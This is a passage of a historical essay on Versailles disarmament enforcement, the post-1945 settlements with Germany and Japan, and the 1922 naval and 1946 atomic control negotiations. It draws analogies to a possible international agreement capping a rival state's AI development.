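Three commissions, for the army, navy and air force, supervised disarmament. Under the articles in the U.S. State Department's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)*, they could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, and Germany had to pay their costs. The largest, the Inter-Allied Military Commission of Control, had 337 officers and about 700 other ranks. It could inspect sites and report violations, but it had to ask the Allied governments to act on them.

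Germany signed the treaty in June 1919, but inspections began only after it took effect in January 1920. Burns and Urquidi describe how hundreds of thousands of weapons passed to civilians in the interim, while paramilitary groups recruited and armed themselves legally.

The commission also struggled to decide what counted as war material. One of its British generals asked whether a field kitchen did, or a block of gun steel not yet bored into a barrel. Factories used nitrogen compounds to make both fertiliser and gunpowder, and another general reported that practically the same machines made sporting and military rifles. German liaison officers, who were responsible for arranging visits, also sometimes failed to turn up, which gave the officer in charge of a site an excuse to refuse entry.

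The commissions still achieved a great deal. By August 1921 the army was down to 100,000 men, conscription had ended and Germany had destroyed the weapons on the Allies' list. In these early years the inspectors complained mainly about delays, while the more deliberate evasion took place largely out of their sight.

General Hans von Seeckt, who led the army from 1920 to 1926, trained his small force as the core of a much larger one and spread the work of the General Staff across other offices. In March 1922 the army signed a preliminary contract with the aircraft maker Junkers to build planes in the Soviet Union, where Allied inspectors could not go. German pilots later trained at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, and tank crews trained near Kazan. Seeckt wrote that the German government should have no official knowledge of these dealings, though leading ministers knew about them in general terms.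 The navy subsidised a design office in The Hague to keep up its expertise in submarines. Burns and Urquidi think that such work by private firms abroad may not have broken the treaty.

Germany's secret rearmament produced few weapons. In 1931 the army had ten operational tanks and 70 military aircraft, and in March 1933 it had enough ammunition for 14 days of war with Poland. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the inspectors missed no important evasion, that secret work before 1933 did not significantly increase Germany's strength, and that it did not speed up after the inspectors left in 1927. They admit that people who break treaties may not leave documents for historians to find.

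But Germany gained more than a count of its weapons shows, because the inspectors could destroy guns but not stop officers from learning how to fight with tanks. General Milne, the head of the British Army, judged in 1930 that the German army was no danger to the peace of Europe, but that it was laying the foundations for a large expansion once politics allowed. It had prototypes, tested designs, trained pilots and thousands of men ready to lead a bigger force.

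### How enforcement came apart

The Allies disagreed from the start about the reason for the violations. France blamed bad faith and wanted to occupy more German territory, while Britain and Italy blamed a weak government struggling with unrest and preferred to negotiate. At a conference in June 1920, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, persuaded the others to accuse Germany of "lack of goodwill" instead of "bad faith".

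Allied threats worked for a time. In May 1921 the Allies gave Germany six days to accept the payment schedule and the remaining disarmament demands, or they would occupy the Ruhr, its main industrial region. Germany accepted and paid the first billion gold marks that summer. But it paid only about 435 million in cash of the roughly three billion due in 1922. Coal deliveries were nearly always short, and in January 1923 the Reparation Commission declared a default, the 34th on coal in 36 months. French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, but Britain did not take part.

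The German government responded with passive resistance. It paid workers in the Ruhr not to cooperate and printed the money to do it, and the mark collapsed. The government also refused to admit French and Belgian inspectors, which stopped military inspections for nearly two years. By punishing Germany for missed payments, France and Belgium lost their best means of checking whether it was disarming.

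Germany gave up passive resistance in September 1923, and the Dawes Plan of 1924 set a new schedule for reparations. Payments would start at one billion marks a year and rise to 2.5 billion, with a large foreign loan, mostly from American investors, to help start them. The inspectors returned in September 1924 and made almost 800 visits in six weeks. They found that Germany had not corrected most of the earlier violations and had committed many new ones, so the Allies kept their troops in the northern Rhineland for an extra year. The troops left after Germany had met some of the Allies' demands and accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925, though several issues remained unsettled. The military commission closed on 31 January 1927, although the two sides still disagreed about fortifications in the east.

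The Young Plan of 1929 reduced the annual payments and spread them out until 1988. In 1931 US President Herbert Hoover proposed suspending them for a year because of the Depression. The Lausanne Conference of 1932 replaced the remaining debt with a final payment of three billion marks, which Germany never made.

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and decided late that year to triple the army to 300,000 men. He concealed the expansion until Germany had recovered the Saar, a coal region that France might otherwise have occupied. In March 1935 he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, about 550,000 men.

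None of this surprised the Allies. In October 1933 French intelligence estimated the German army at about 140,000 men, a figure that Burns and Urquidi call quite accurate. France had sent Britain a dossier on German rearmament that August. The British War Office agreed with 90% of it, but the Foreign Office avoided discussing it for months because it feared that an accusation would disrupt disarmament talks in Geneva. In April 1935 the League of Nations, the international body set up after the war, condemned Germany's return to conscription but imposed no penalty. Two months later Britain signed an agreement with Germany that in effect ended the treaty's limits on the German navy.

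### Too harsh or too weakly enforced?

The popular view that a vindictive peace produced Hitler owes much to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who resigned from the British delegation in Paris and published *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* in 1919. He argued that Germany could pay reparations only by exporting more than it imported, while the treaty took away much of the coal, iron and shipping it needed to do so. He estimated that Germany could pay at most 40 billion gold marks, and warned that if the victors set out to impoverish central Europe, "vengeance, I dare predict, will not limp".

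The French economist Étienne Mantoux answered Keynes in *The Carthaginian Peace*, published in 1946 after Mantoux had died in the war. Keynes had expected Germans to save less than two billion marks a year, but by 1925 they were saving more than six billion. Mantoux also pointed to rearmament. Hitler said in 1939 that he had spent 90 billion marks on it in just over six years, and even if he exaggerated, he spent far more each year than reparations had ever cost. This shows that a determined German government could raise the money at home. It is weaker evidence that Germany could have paid its creditors, because marks could buy tanks from German factories but reparations required foreign currency. Germany would have had to earn that currency through exports, and Britain did not want to be flooded with them.

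Marks makes the stronger case against Keynes, because it rests on what Germany was asked to pay and how its leaders behaved. The realistic demand of 1921 was much closer to Keynes's maximum than to 132 billion. Germany blamed reparations for its inflation, but prices had begun rising during the war, and they soared between mid-1921 and the end of 1922, when it was paying very little. Government records from 1922 and 1923 show German leaders postponing tax reform and a stable currency in the hope of getting the debt reduced. The expectation of future payments might explain part of the inflation, since investors who foresee a huge debt will move their money abroad, but it doesn't explain why the government put off the remedies.

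So Germany could have paid a good deal more than it did, but it is doubtful that the Allies could have kept forcing it to pay. France had about 39 million people to Germany's 60 million or more, and had lost its alliance with Russia in the revolution of 1917. The United States never ratified the treaty, and the promised British and American guarantee of French security also lapsed. France therefore needed British help, but British leaders believed that Britain's economy depended on a quick German recovery. Marks herself describes France as inherently weaker than Germany. If the Allies could not sustain the pressure, better enforcement was hardly a realistic alternative to a different treaty.

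A third view starts from this weakness. The French journalist Jacques Bainville wrote in 1920 that the peace was too gentle for what was harsh in it, because it gave Germans a permanent grievance but left them in a single state, with most of their industry, beside small new countries that could not stop them. Later events fit this description well, but so would almost any failed compromise. Bainville's argument also does not explain why the settlement held for more than a decade and then collapsed within a few years.

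The timing suggests that the Depression was decisive in the Nazis' rise. In 1929 German nationalists forced a plebiscite on a law rejecting the war-guilt clause. The grievance was widely shared, and even the government opposing the law insisted that every German cabinet had rejected the charge of guilt. Yet only 13.8% of registered voters took part, and the proposal failed. The Nazi party's share of the vote grew from 2.6% in 1928 to 18.3% in September 1930 and 37.3% in July 1932, as unemployment rose to about six million. The Allies were easing their terms throughout this period, and the last occupying troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, before the Nazis' first big success.

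Reparations still contributed to the crash. As Marks notes, Germany financed its payments in the late 1920s chiefly through government borrowing and foreign investment, which left it vulnerable when American lending dried up. Domestic politics also helped bring Hitler to power. The Nazi vote had fallen to 33% by the end of 1932, but President Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor because he and his advisers believed they could control him.

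Marks is therefore more convincing than Keynes on the size of the reparations bill, and Bainville is more convincing than either on the balance of power. The treaty gave Hitler a popular cause and set limits that he could break once the Allies had lost the will to enforce them, but it did not make his rise inevitable.

### What would recur in an AI settlement

If a leading power got a trailing rival to cap its AI research and admit inspectors, the inspectors would face the same problem that Germany's nitrogen plants posed, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train a military model. Some of the forbidden work could also move abroad, as German pilot training moved to Lipetsk, if a third country hosted the rival's researchers or rented computing capacity to it. The agreement would need to cover such work from the start, because much of what Germany did abroad was arguably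 legal.

A cap on training runs would also leave the rival with its knowledge. Its researchers could keep improving their methods on small models, much as Seeckt used a small army to prepare a large one. A delay between signing and inspection would be even more harmful than in 1919, because one person can copy a trained model onto a few drives, while hiding 100,000 rifles takes many people and barns.

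The leading power would probably need allies to help enforce the cap, and they might disagree about whether a violation was deliberate, especially if some of them sold the rival chips or bought its goods. The leading power and its allies could make such disagreements less harmful by agreeing beforehand on a penalty for each kind of breach, and by choosing penalties that would not give the rival a reason to expel the inspectors. If the leading power called the cap a first step towards limits for everyone, it would have to accept limits itself, or the rival could complain, as Germany did, that the promised general limits had not followed.

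A leading AI power could not enforce terms on a nuclear-armed rival the way the Allies did on Germany. Germany let foreign officers inspect any site they chose because it had lost a war, and when it defaulted on reparations, France and Belgium could occupy the Ruhr. Such a rival would have to consent to inspections, and nobody could safely occupy its industrial heartland. There would also be no war damage to justify reparations, so the leading power could avoid the resentment they caused in Germany.

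The Allies also had plenty of time to act. Hitler's plan to triple the army took about 18 months to carry out, and French intelligence followed its progress for most of that period. A rival that had kept its researchers, a copy of its best model and a hidden store of chips might exceed a cap much faster, and the leading power would have to decide how to respond while the evidence was still uncertain.

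## Rebuilding and binding a defeated rival: Germany and Japan after 1945

West Germany and Japan became allies of the countries that had defeated them, and neither has since used force to recover what it lost. Most of the terms imposed on them were harsher than those of 1919, although the usual explanation for this outcome is that the United States had learned from Versailles and treated them generously. Germany lost about a quarter of its 1937 territory, some 12 million Germans fled or were expelled from eastern Europe, and four foreign armies governed the country. Japan lost its empire and spent nearly seven years under American occupation. The generosity came later, when the United States departed from its original plan by helping both countries recover and accepting them as partners.

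### The first plan, and why Washington dropped it

In September 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, proposed to break up Germany and strip the Ruhr of its heavy industry. His aide Harry Dexter White described the plan to other departments in more extreme terms than the written version used, according to Teaching American History's *Documents on Plans for Postwar Germany* (1944). Two weeks later, in Quebec, President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill approved a memorandum that looked forward to a Germany "primarily agricultural and pastoral in its character". Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, objected, comparing the idea to turning the Black Country, an English industrial region, into rural Devonshire, according to a passage reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the conference.

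Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had already attacked the plan in a memorandum now in Teaching American History's collection. Germany had been the largest supplier of ten European countries, he wrote, and its trade supported about 30 million more people than its farmland had. Keeping Germans at subsistence level, however hard they worked, would "tend to breed war", he argued. He preferred to leave the Ruhr's industry standing and put it under outside control, trusteeship or foreign ownership.

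Roosevelt backed away from the plan after it leaked to the press, but some of its thinking survived in JCS 1067, the April 1945 directive to the commander of American forces in Germany. The *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945), reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, barred him from taking steps towards Germany's "economic rehabilitation" and from letting living standards there rise above those of any neighbouring Allied country. He was to prevent starvation, and any disease or unrest that would endanger his troops.

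By 1947 this policy had become expensive. According to a World Bank paper, industrial production in the three western zones that year was only 34% of its 1938 level because of disorganisation, price controls, rationing and official ceilings. Szymczak (1947), a governor of the US Federal Reserve, pointed out that farms in the American and British zones could supply the non-farm population with only about 1,000 calories per person a day, less than half the United Nations minimum. The United States could either give Germany food indefinitely or let it manufacture goods to pay for its own food.

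Edwin Pauley (1947), Truman's adviser on reparations, wrote that the review then under way was meant to relieve American taxpayers, meet Europe's need for goods, support the peace and make sure that Germany could not wage war again. He accepted that Germany had to recover, but warned that fear of Russia should not drive the United States into "blind flight in the opposite direction", towards restoring German economic dominance. The diplomat George Kennan, who ran the State Department's new Policy Planning Staff, gave priority to the rest of the continent. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff*, he wanted the western zones of Germany to contribute as much as possible to the recovery of western Europe, where Washington feared that poverty would help communist parties.

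Fear of communism probably sped up the reversal, but the cost of food would have forced some change anyway. A new directive replaced JCS 1067 on 15 July 1947. According to USFET's *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947), a US Army newsletter, the directive now stated that a prosperous Europe needed "a stable and productive Germany". It kept the ban on rearmament and required Germany's export earnings to pay first for its imports. American loans had paid for reparations in the 1920s, and the directive ruled out using American money that way again. In August the American and British authorities raised the ceiling on industry in their zones to roughly the 1936 level. The plan of March 1946 had aimed at little more than half the 1938 level.

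American policy in Japan changed in a similar way. The orders of 1945 gave General Douglas MacArthur, who led the occupation, no responsibility for rebuilding the economy, and Pauley recommended shipping much of Japan's heavy industry to the countries it had invaded. In late 1947 Kennan's staff warned that occupying Japan and parts of Germany and Austria was becoming harder and less useful as the war receded, according to the Office of the Historian's *Policy Planning Staff Files*. In October 1948 Truman made economic recovery a main aim in Japan. American officials then scaled back the break-up of Japan's large business groups, stopped removing factories, balanced the budget and fixed the exchange rate. From 1950, American military orders for the Korean War further boosted Japanese industry.

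### The parts of the settlement

Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion in Marshall aid, roughly 5% of one year's American output. The aid added about 2% a year to the recipients' combined national income. West Germany received about $1.4 billion, or 11% of the total, less than Britain, France or Italy. Most of the aid arrived as food, fuel, raw materials and machinery. Governments sold these goods at home and put the proceeds into special funds, which they could spend only with American approval.

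**Joint control of coal and steel.** In 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting French and German coal and steel, the basis of any arms industry, under a common authority. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Coal and Steel Community the next year. Its High Authority could collect a levy from firms, demand information, fine those that broke the rules and, in a crisis, set production quotas.

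These rules bound every member, whereas the Allied inspectors of the 1920s had examined only Germany and an international authority set up in 1949 had controlled only the Ruhr. West Germany therefore gained equal status, and France gained a say over German industry that did not depend on keeping troops there. The High Authority was weaker in practice than on paper. When it asked for emergency powers during a coal glut in 1959, the member governments refused.

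**Debt relief.** The London Debt Agreement of 1953 covered Germany's prewar debts, including the Dawes and Young loans, and its debts for postwar aid. The creditors cut the total of roughly 30 billion Deutschmarks by about half and spread the payments over decades. They expected Germany to pay out of its export earnings, which gave them a reason to buy its goods. They also postponed the question of reparations until a final peace settlement. As a result, West Germany knew what it owed and could afford to pay it, unlike Germany in 1921.

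**Limits on armed force.** Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution, which MacArthur's staff drafted, renounces war and says that Japan will not maintain armed forces. The United States soon regretted the ban on armed forces. After the Korean War began, MacArthur ordered Japan to create a 75,000-man police reserve, which grew into today's Self-Defense Forces. West Germany had no army until 1955, when it joined NATO, the American-led military alliance. The West German government promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and put its new divisions under NATO command.

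The United States kept troops in both Germany and Japan. In Germany, they deterred the Soviet Union and reassured France and other neighbours that German rearmament would not threaten them. The 1951 peace treaty with Japan limited reparations to what the country could afford, and a security treaty signed the same day let American forces stay, though the United States did not formally commit to defending Japan until 1960. With American protection, neither country needed to build a large independent force, or nuclear weapons, to feel safe from its neighbours.

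### How much the aid achieved

The first histories treated the Marshall Plan as a huge economic success. Crafts (2011) describes how opinion changed after 1984, when the historian Alan Milward argued that the aid had little direct effect on growth and that the United States had failed to remake Europe to its own design. A rough calculation supports his claim about growth. If governments had invested all of the aid and earned a generous 15% a year on it, aid worth 2% of national income would have added about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, whereas West Germany's economy grew by around 8% a year in the 1950s.

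The economists Bradford De Long and Barry Eichengreen therefore looked to the plan's conditions to explain its effect. In their account, American officials used the aid to push governments towards balanced budgets, stable currencies and free markets, and the money made these reforms less painful. Crafts likens this to the loans the World Bank later offered in return for economic reform. Other researchers found that the aid relieved particular shortages. Knut Borchardt and Christoph Buchheim argued that imported raw materials helped West German manufacturing recover faster. But *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951* also cites work by Eichengreen and Marc Uzan, who thought most such effects were temporary and doubted even their size.

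West German industry began its rapid recovery in the summer of 1948, after the occupying powers replaced the currency and German officials lifted many price controls. Output rose by about half in six months, before much Marshall aid had arrived. Lifting restrictions probably did more for Germany than the aid did.

Kennan expected the programme's main benefit to be political and psychological rather than economic. In a passage reproduced in MountainRunner.us' *Certain Aspects of the European Recovery Problem from the U.S. Standpoint* (2015), he wrote that much of its value would lie in its "psychological political by-products", especially Europeans' confidence that they had a secure future alongside the Western powers. This is plausible but hard to test, because the aid, the troops and the alliance all encouraged that confidence.

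### Ikenberry's theory of restraint

The best-known explanation for the settlement's durability comes from the political scientist John Ikenberry. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) starts from the choice facing a state that has just won a major war. The winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or try to build an order that they will accept. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so the winner has to convince them that it will do neither.

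A winning state can bind itself as well as weaker states through institutions such as NATO, which limit how it may use its power and give weaker states regular ways to influence its decisions. In return, the weaker states accept rules that favour the winner and are likely to outlast the peak of its power. Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, which "limit[s] the returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner cannot use one victory to keep it out of power permanently.

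This is a possible answer to the commitment problem. If institutions make it hard for the leading power to cut a declining rival's share later, the rival can accept a promise of that share today instead of fighting.

Ikenberry expects this to work best when the winner is much more powerful than the others and when the states involved are democracies. A large gap in power gives the winner more to offer and the others more to fear. Open debate in a democracy lets foreigners see what its government intends and lobby it, and a democratic government finds it harder to abandon its commitments. Britain's attempt to build such an order in 1815 was limited partly because rulers such as Tsar Alexander could not bind themselves. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was possible in 1919, but that Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and the Allies' quarrels prevented it. Even after 1945, the United States tried to bind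 other states while keeping itself as free as it could.

### The realist reply

Realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, argue that West Germany and Japan had little choice but to cooperate, because they faced the Soviet Union, needed American protection and had American troops on their soil. Some American planners also thought in these terms. In *Résumé of World Situation*, his survey of November 1947, Kennan argued that the United States could not go on resisting Soviet expansion almost alone and should build up other countries in Europe and Asia as a counterweight.

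In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry concedes that the Cold War makes it hard to measure how much the institutions mattered, so he treats the years after 1991 as the better test. Many realists expected that once the Soviet threat was gone, NATO would weaken and Germany and Japan would start competing with the United States. Neither happened, and Ikenberry argues that realists had overlooked how firmly the institutions bound their members together.

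Realists have since offered other explanations for the alliance's survival. William Wohlforth argued that the United States had become too strong for anyone to balance against. The Soviet collapse also removed only one of the possible causes, since the American troops, the trade and the democratic governments remained. The alliance's survival therefore counts against the view that a common enemy alone held it together, but does not show that the institutions did.

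The Soviet Union took heavy reparations from its zone of Germany, and East Germany received no Marshall aid. East Germany also never went to war to reverse the defeat of 1945, because Soviet troops made that impossible. Peace thus lasted more than 40 years despite harsh terms, but Soviet troops had to crush an uprising in 1953, and the government had to build a wall to stop its citizens from leaving. The government collapsed within months in 1989, once Moscow would no longer use force to save it. West Germany, by contrast, had stayed in the Western alliance by choice, through changes of government and after regaining its own army.

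Occupation can explain why neither German state tried to reverse the defeat, but prosperity and equal status better explain why most West Germans came to support the settlement. These benefits could win support partly because total defeat had discredited the old leaders and the occupiers had removed many of them from power. The occupiers also oversaw new constitutions. Lo and colleagues linked this kind of imposed change to a longer peace. The German and Japanese cases therefore cannot show that generous terms would reconcile an undefeated government to a lower rank.

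### Why the Soviet Union turned down the aid

By 1947 the main rival of the United States was the Soviet Union, which rejected the Marshall Plan although the offer was formally open to it. Stalin was interested at first. Parrish and Narinsky (1994), in *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947*, used newly opened Soviet archives to trace how his position changed. Parrish finds that in early 1947 Stalin still hoped for a negotiated settlement with the West, especially over Germany, and that Soviet leaders thought the plan might help pay for Soviet reconstruction.

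As the details emerged, Soviet leaders concluded that the United States wanted to organise western Europe into a bloc and draw eastern Europe away from Moscow. They were partly right about eastern Europe. Kennan's principles for the programme left it open to Czechoslovakia and other states "within the Russian orbit", and gave the United States the right to cut off aid at once if communists misused it. The plan also weakened the Soviet negotiating position. In a May 1947 lecture, *Problem of US Foreign Policy after Moscow* (Marshall Foundation), Kennan said that the Soviets believed western Europe could not recover without eastern resources, and expected to demand political concessions in return for them.

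At talks in Paris, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, wanted each country to submit its own list of needs. Britain and France insisted on a joint programme that would require governments to share information about their economies. Molotov walked out on 2 July (HISTORY.com, *Soviet Union rejects Marshall Plan assistance*, 2009). A week later Stalin met a Czechoslovak delegation in Moscow (minutes introduced and analysed by Kaplan and Mastný), and Czechoslovakia withdrew its acceptance of the invitation to Paris.

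The Soviet Union had economic and military objections too. Joining the Marshall Plan could have left eastern Europe supplying food and raw materials to the West when Moscow wanted it to industrialise, as American Foreign Relations' *Containment* explains. The introduction to Vyshinsky (1947), in *A Soviet Criticism of the Truman Doctrine and Marshall Plan*, adds that the Soviets feared Germany would recover and rearm. The war with Germany had ended only two years earlier, after killing around 27 million Soviet citizens.

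American officials saw the refusal as proof of Soviet aggression. Parrish reads it as mainly defensive, the response of a weaker state that feared American economic power, though it led Stalin to tighten his control of eastern Europe. The archives were still incomplete in 1994, and Soviet rule was harsh for Czechs and Poles whatever the motive. But the motive matters when designing an offer, because a frightened state might have accepted aid that did not threaten its hold on its neighbours, while one set on conquest would have refused almost any terms.

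The simplified model can describe the Soviet choice. Suppose aid would add 0.1 to a rival's share, but its conditions would subtract 0.15 through lost influence and security. Accepting would reduce the rival's share by 0.05, even if the country offering the aid considered it generous.

### What carries over to a rival with nuclear weapons

A leading AI power would have less room for mistakes because it could not occupy a nuclear-armed rival. The United States was able to start with a harsh occupation directive, JCS 1067, and abandon it two years later because it governed its part of Germany throughout. A rival that kept its own government could respond to a harsh first offer by racing or cheating, and might then refuse to negotiate over a better one.

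American protection would be hard to reproduce as well. West Germany and Japan wanted American troops because they feared a third country. China would mainly fear the leading power, which could promise only to restrain itself. A danger from AI that threatened both countries, such as a system neither could control, might replace the common enemy, but only if both governments feared it more than they feared each other.

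The Coal and Steel Community is a more promising precedent, because its members joined by treaty and accepted the same rules. A comparable body for AI might license the largest data centres in every member country, including the leading power's own. But West Germany was trading foreign control of its industry for shared control. A rival that already controlled its own industry would be giving up freedom, so it would want something substantial in return, such as access to chips or a real vote on the rules.

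Ikenberry's theory fits the leading power's allies better than its main rival. Japan, South Korea and Europe's democracies could also trail far behind in AI, and they already belong to institutions through which they can influence Washington. Binding them more closely might discourage them from building rival systems. But the events of 1947 suggest China could see such a bloc as a threat, particularly if the leading power used AI benefits to win over China's partners.

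An offer to the rival itself would be more likely to succeed if it left the rival's political system and alliances alone. It would still have to include inspection, because the leading power would need to know the rival was not using the benefits to build weapons. Molotov objected to revealing even ordinary economic plans. Inspectors who checked only a country's computing capacity and its uses would ask for less than the Marshall planners did, but a government that regarded its data centres as military secrets might still refuse them.

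## Settling with a rival that was never conquered

Japan in 1922, the Soviet Union in 1946 and Russia in the 1990s all negotiated with a United States that was ahead of them. All three kept their governments, their armies and the ability to refuse a deal, as a country that fell behind in AI probably would. The United States had more money and shipyards than Japan in 1922, the only atomic bombs in 1946, and a lead over Russia in almost everything except nuclear weapons after 1991.

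### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War and then began racing to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan planned to have eight modern ships of each kind, and in 1921 it spent almost a third of its national budget on its navy. The United States could afford to outbuild both rivals, but Congress did not want to pay for it.

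Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 by listing the ships each country should scrap, beginning with 30 of America's own. He proposed to stop building capital ships for ten years and fix the tonnage of the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 5:5:3.

Japan's naval planners wanted a fleet 70% as strong as America's. They believed an American fleet would lose strength crossing the Pacific and would have to start about 50% stronger than Japan's to win. A 70% ratio would leave the Americans only 43% stronger, while a 60% ratio would leave them 67% stronger. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, accepted 60% anyway. He recognised that mutual limits would also shrink the American fleet, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. Yamamoto Isoroku, the admiral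 who later planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, also thought Japan could not win a building race. The encyclopedia article *Washington Naval Treaty* quotes his view that the ratio suited Japan because it was "a treaty to restrict the other parties".

Katō obtained two concessions. The United States and Britain agreed not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which made Japan harder to attack. Japan also kept a new battleship, the Mutsu, which Hughes had wanted to scrap. In return, the United States completed two more battleships and Britain won the right to build two (Naval Gazing, 2018).

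During these talks, American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so Hughes knew that Tokyo would settle for 60% if he held out. One of the codebreakers, Herbert Yardley, revealed this in a 1931 book that sold widely in Japan and gave opponents of the treaty another reason to call it unfair. A leading AI power might also be able to read a rival's instructions to its negotiators, but it would run the same risk that later exposure would discredit the agreement.

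The treaty saved a great deal of money. The five signatories, including France and Italy, had to scrap more than 1.6 million tons of ships, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), and Japan's naval budget fell by more than a third in two years. The United States secured naval parity with Britain and the end of Britain's alliance with Japan, according to Weapons and Warfare. Losing its only major ally hurt Japan, although the treaty also removed the threat of a much larger American fleet.

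Competition then moved to other ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but did not limit their number, so the navies built many of about that size. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, mainly because Britain and the United States disagreed. The London treaty of 1930 capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, as the text published by NavWeaps shows.

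The Washington treaty also let the signatories turn some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, which navies still regarded as experimental. Japan's two conversions, the Akagi and the Kaga, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The negotiators had capped capital ships, which they thought would decide a war, and the navies used the spare hulls for carriers, which turned out to matter more. An AI agreement that capped only the largest training runs could have a similar effect if the parties put their effort into running millions of copies of smaller models.

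**The ratio in Japanese politics.** Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert and no relation of its leader, had opposed the 60% ratio from the start. He argued that Japan had the same right to arm as any other great power. By 1930 he was chief of the Naval General Staff. The London treaty that year again gave Japan 60% of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, although its overall share of the smaller ships came close to 70%. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted these terms over Katō's objections. Opponents accused Hamaguchi of usurping the emperor's command of the armed forces. A nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the following year.

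Officers who opposed the treaties then forced the treaties' supporters out of senior posts. At talks in 1934, Japan demanded an equal upper limit for all three navies. When the other two countries refused, Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington treaty. The limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

It is hard to say how far the ratio itself caused this. Japan tolerated the ratio throughout the 1920s, when civilian party cabinets mostly governed and wanted to save money. A 1924 American law barring Japanese immigrants, the Depression and the Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 all strengthened the nationalists before Japan withdrew. But the ratio was an unusually convenient grievance because it expressed Japan's lower rank as a number that any voter or junior officer could understand.

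Leaving the treaty made Japan's position worse. In 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the US Navy, and by 1941 Japanese planners expected their fleet to fall from about 70% of American strength to about 30% by 1944. The expected decline became an argument for attacking while Japan still had a chance. Yamamoto had been right that the treaty held back the stronger side, but Japan's leaders had been persuaded by an argument about rank instead.

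A leading AI power could reduce this problem by setting limits that are the same on paper for every country, such as one maximum size for training runs, instead of giving each country a fixed share of the world's compute. The leading power would give up more of its advantage under equal limits, since its rival could catch up to the cap. Verifying compliance would also take far more inspection than the 1922 naval treaty did, because its signatories could count one another's battleships without sending inspectors.

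### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic energy under an international agency and eventually give up its own bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) examines the offer for lessons about AI, because influential people in the leading state seriously considered giving up a monopoly.

The original proposal came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a group of consultants that included David Lilienthal and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their report of March 1946 concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from using peaceful atomic plants to make bombs. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, run the mines and carry out all the dangerous work. A secret national mine would be a violation in itself, so inspectors who found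 one would not need to work out what the uranium was for.

The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. If the agreement collapsed, each power could seize the plants on its own soil, so none would begin the next arms race far ahead. Los Alamos National Laboratory notes that the design depended more on openness and cooperation than on punishment. The design also included the mistaken assumption that nuclear fuel could be treated to make it useless for weapons.

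Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas, and he made the plan tougher on violators and easier on private mining companies. In June he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a very different plan.

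| | Acheson-Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of control | An international agency owns the uranium and runs all dangerous work | The agency runs dangerous work and inspects or licenses the rest | States promise not to make or use atomic weapons |
| Response to violations | Early warning, so that other states can react | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country's own courts, with the veto kept |
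| When the US gives up its bombs | At the end | At the end, after a survey of Soviet resources | Within three months |

Baruch spent much of the negotiation on the veto, which let any of the Security Council's five permanent members block a decision. He wanted to remove it in atomic matters so that a violator could not block its own punishment. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought this pointless because the only serious penalty for a Soviet violation would be war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Council decided.

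The order of the steps in the Baruch Plan mattered more. Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. The plan's first stage required it to give up both, while the United States kept its bombs and made more. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn what it wanted and then refuse to go further. The United States could also have used a list of Soviet atomic sites to choose bombing targets.

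In the simplified model, the survey would have lowered the Soviet chance of a successful challenge (p) before the United States had delivered any of the promised share (s). Moscow would have had to trust a promise that Washington had less and less reason to keep. Gromyko's plan had the opposite flaw. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union kept its much larger army in Europe and faced little inspection.

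In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a Soviet veto. By then neither the United States nor the Soviet Union expected agreement, and both were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

**The end of the monopoly.** The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the American government's chief science advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to take much longer, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium. One American war plan assumed the American monopoly would probably last until 1956. Groves had approved an official account of how the project worked, believing it would be of little use to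 the Soviet Union, but the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation.

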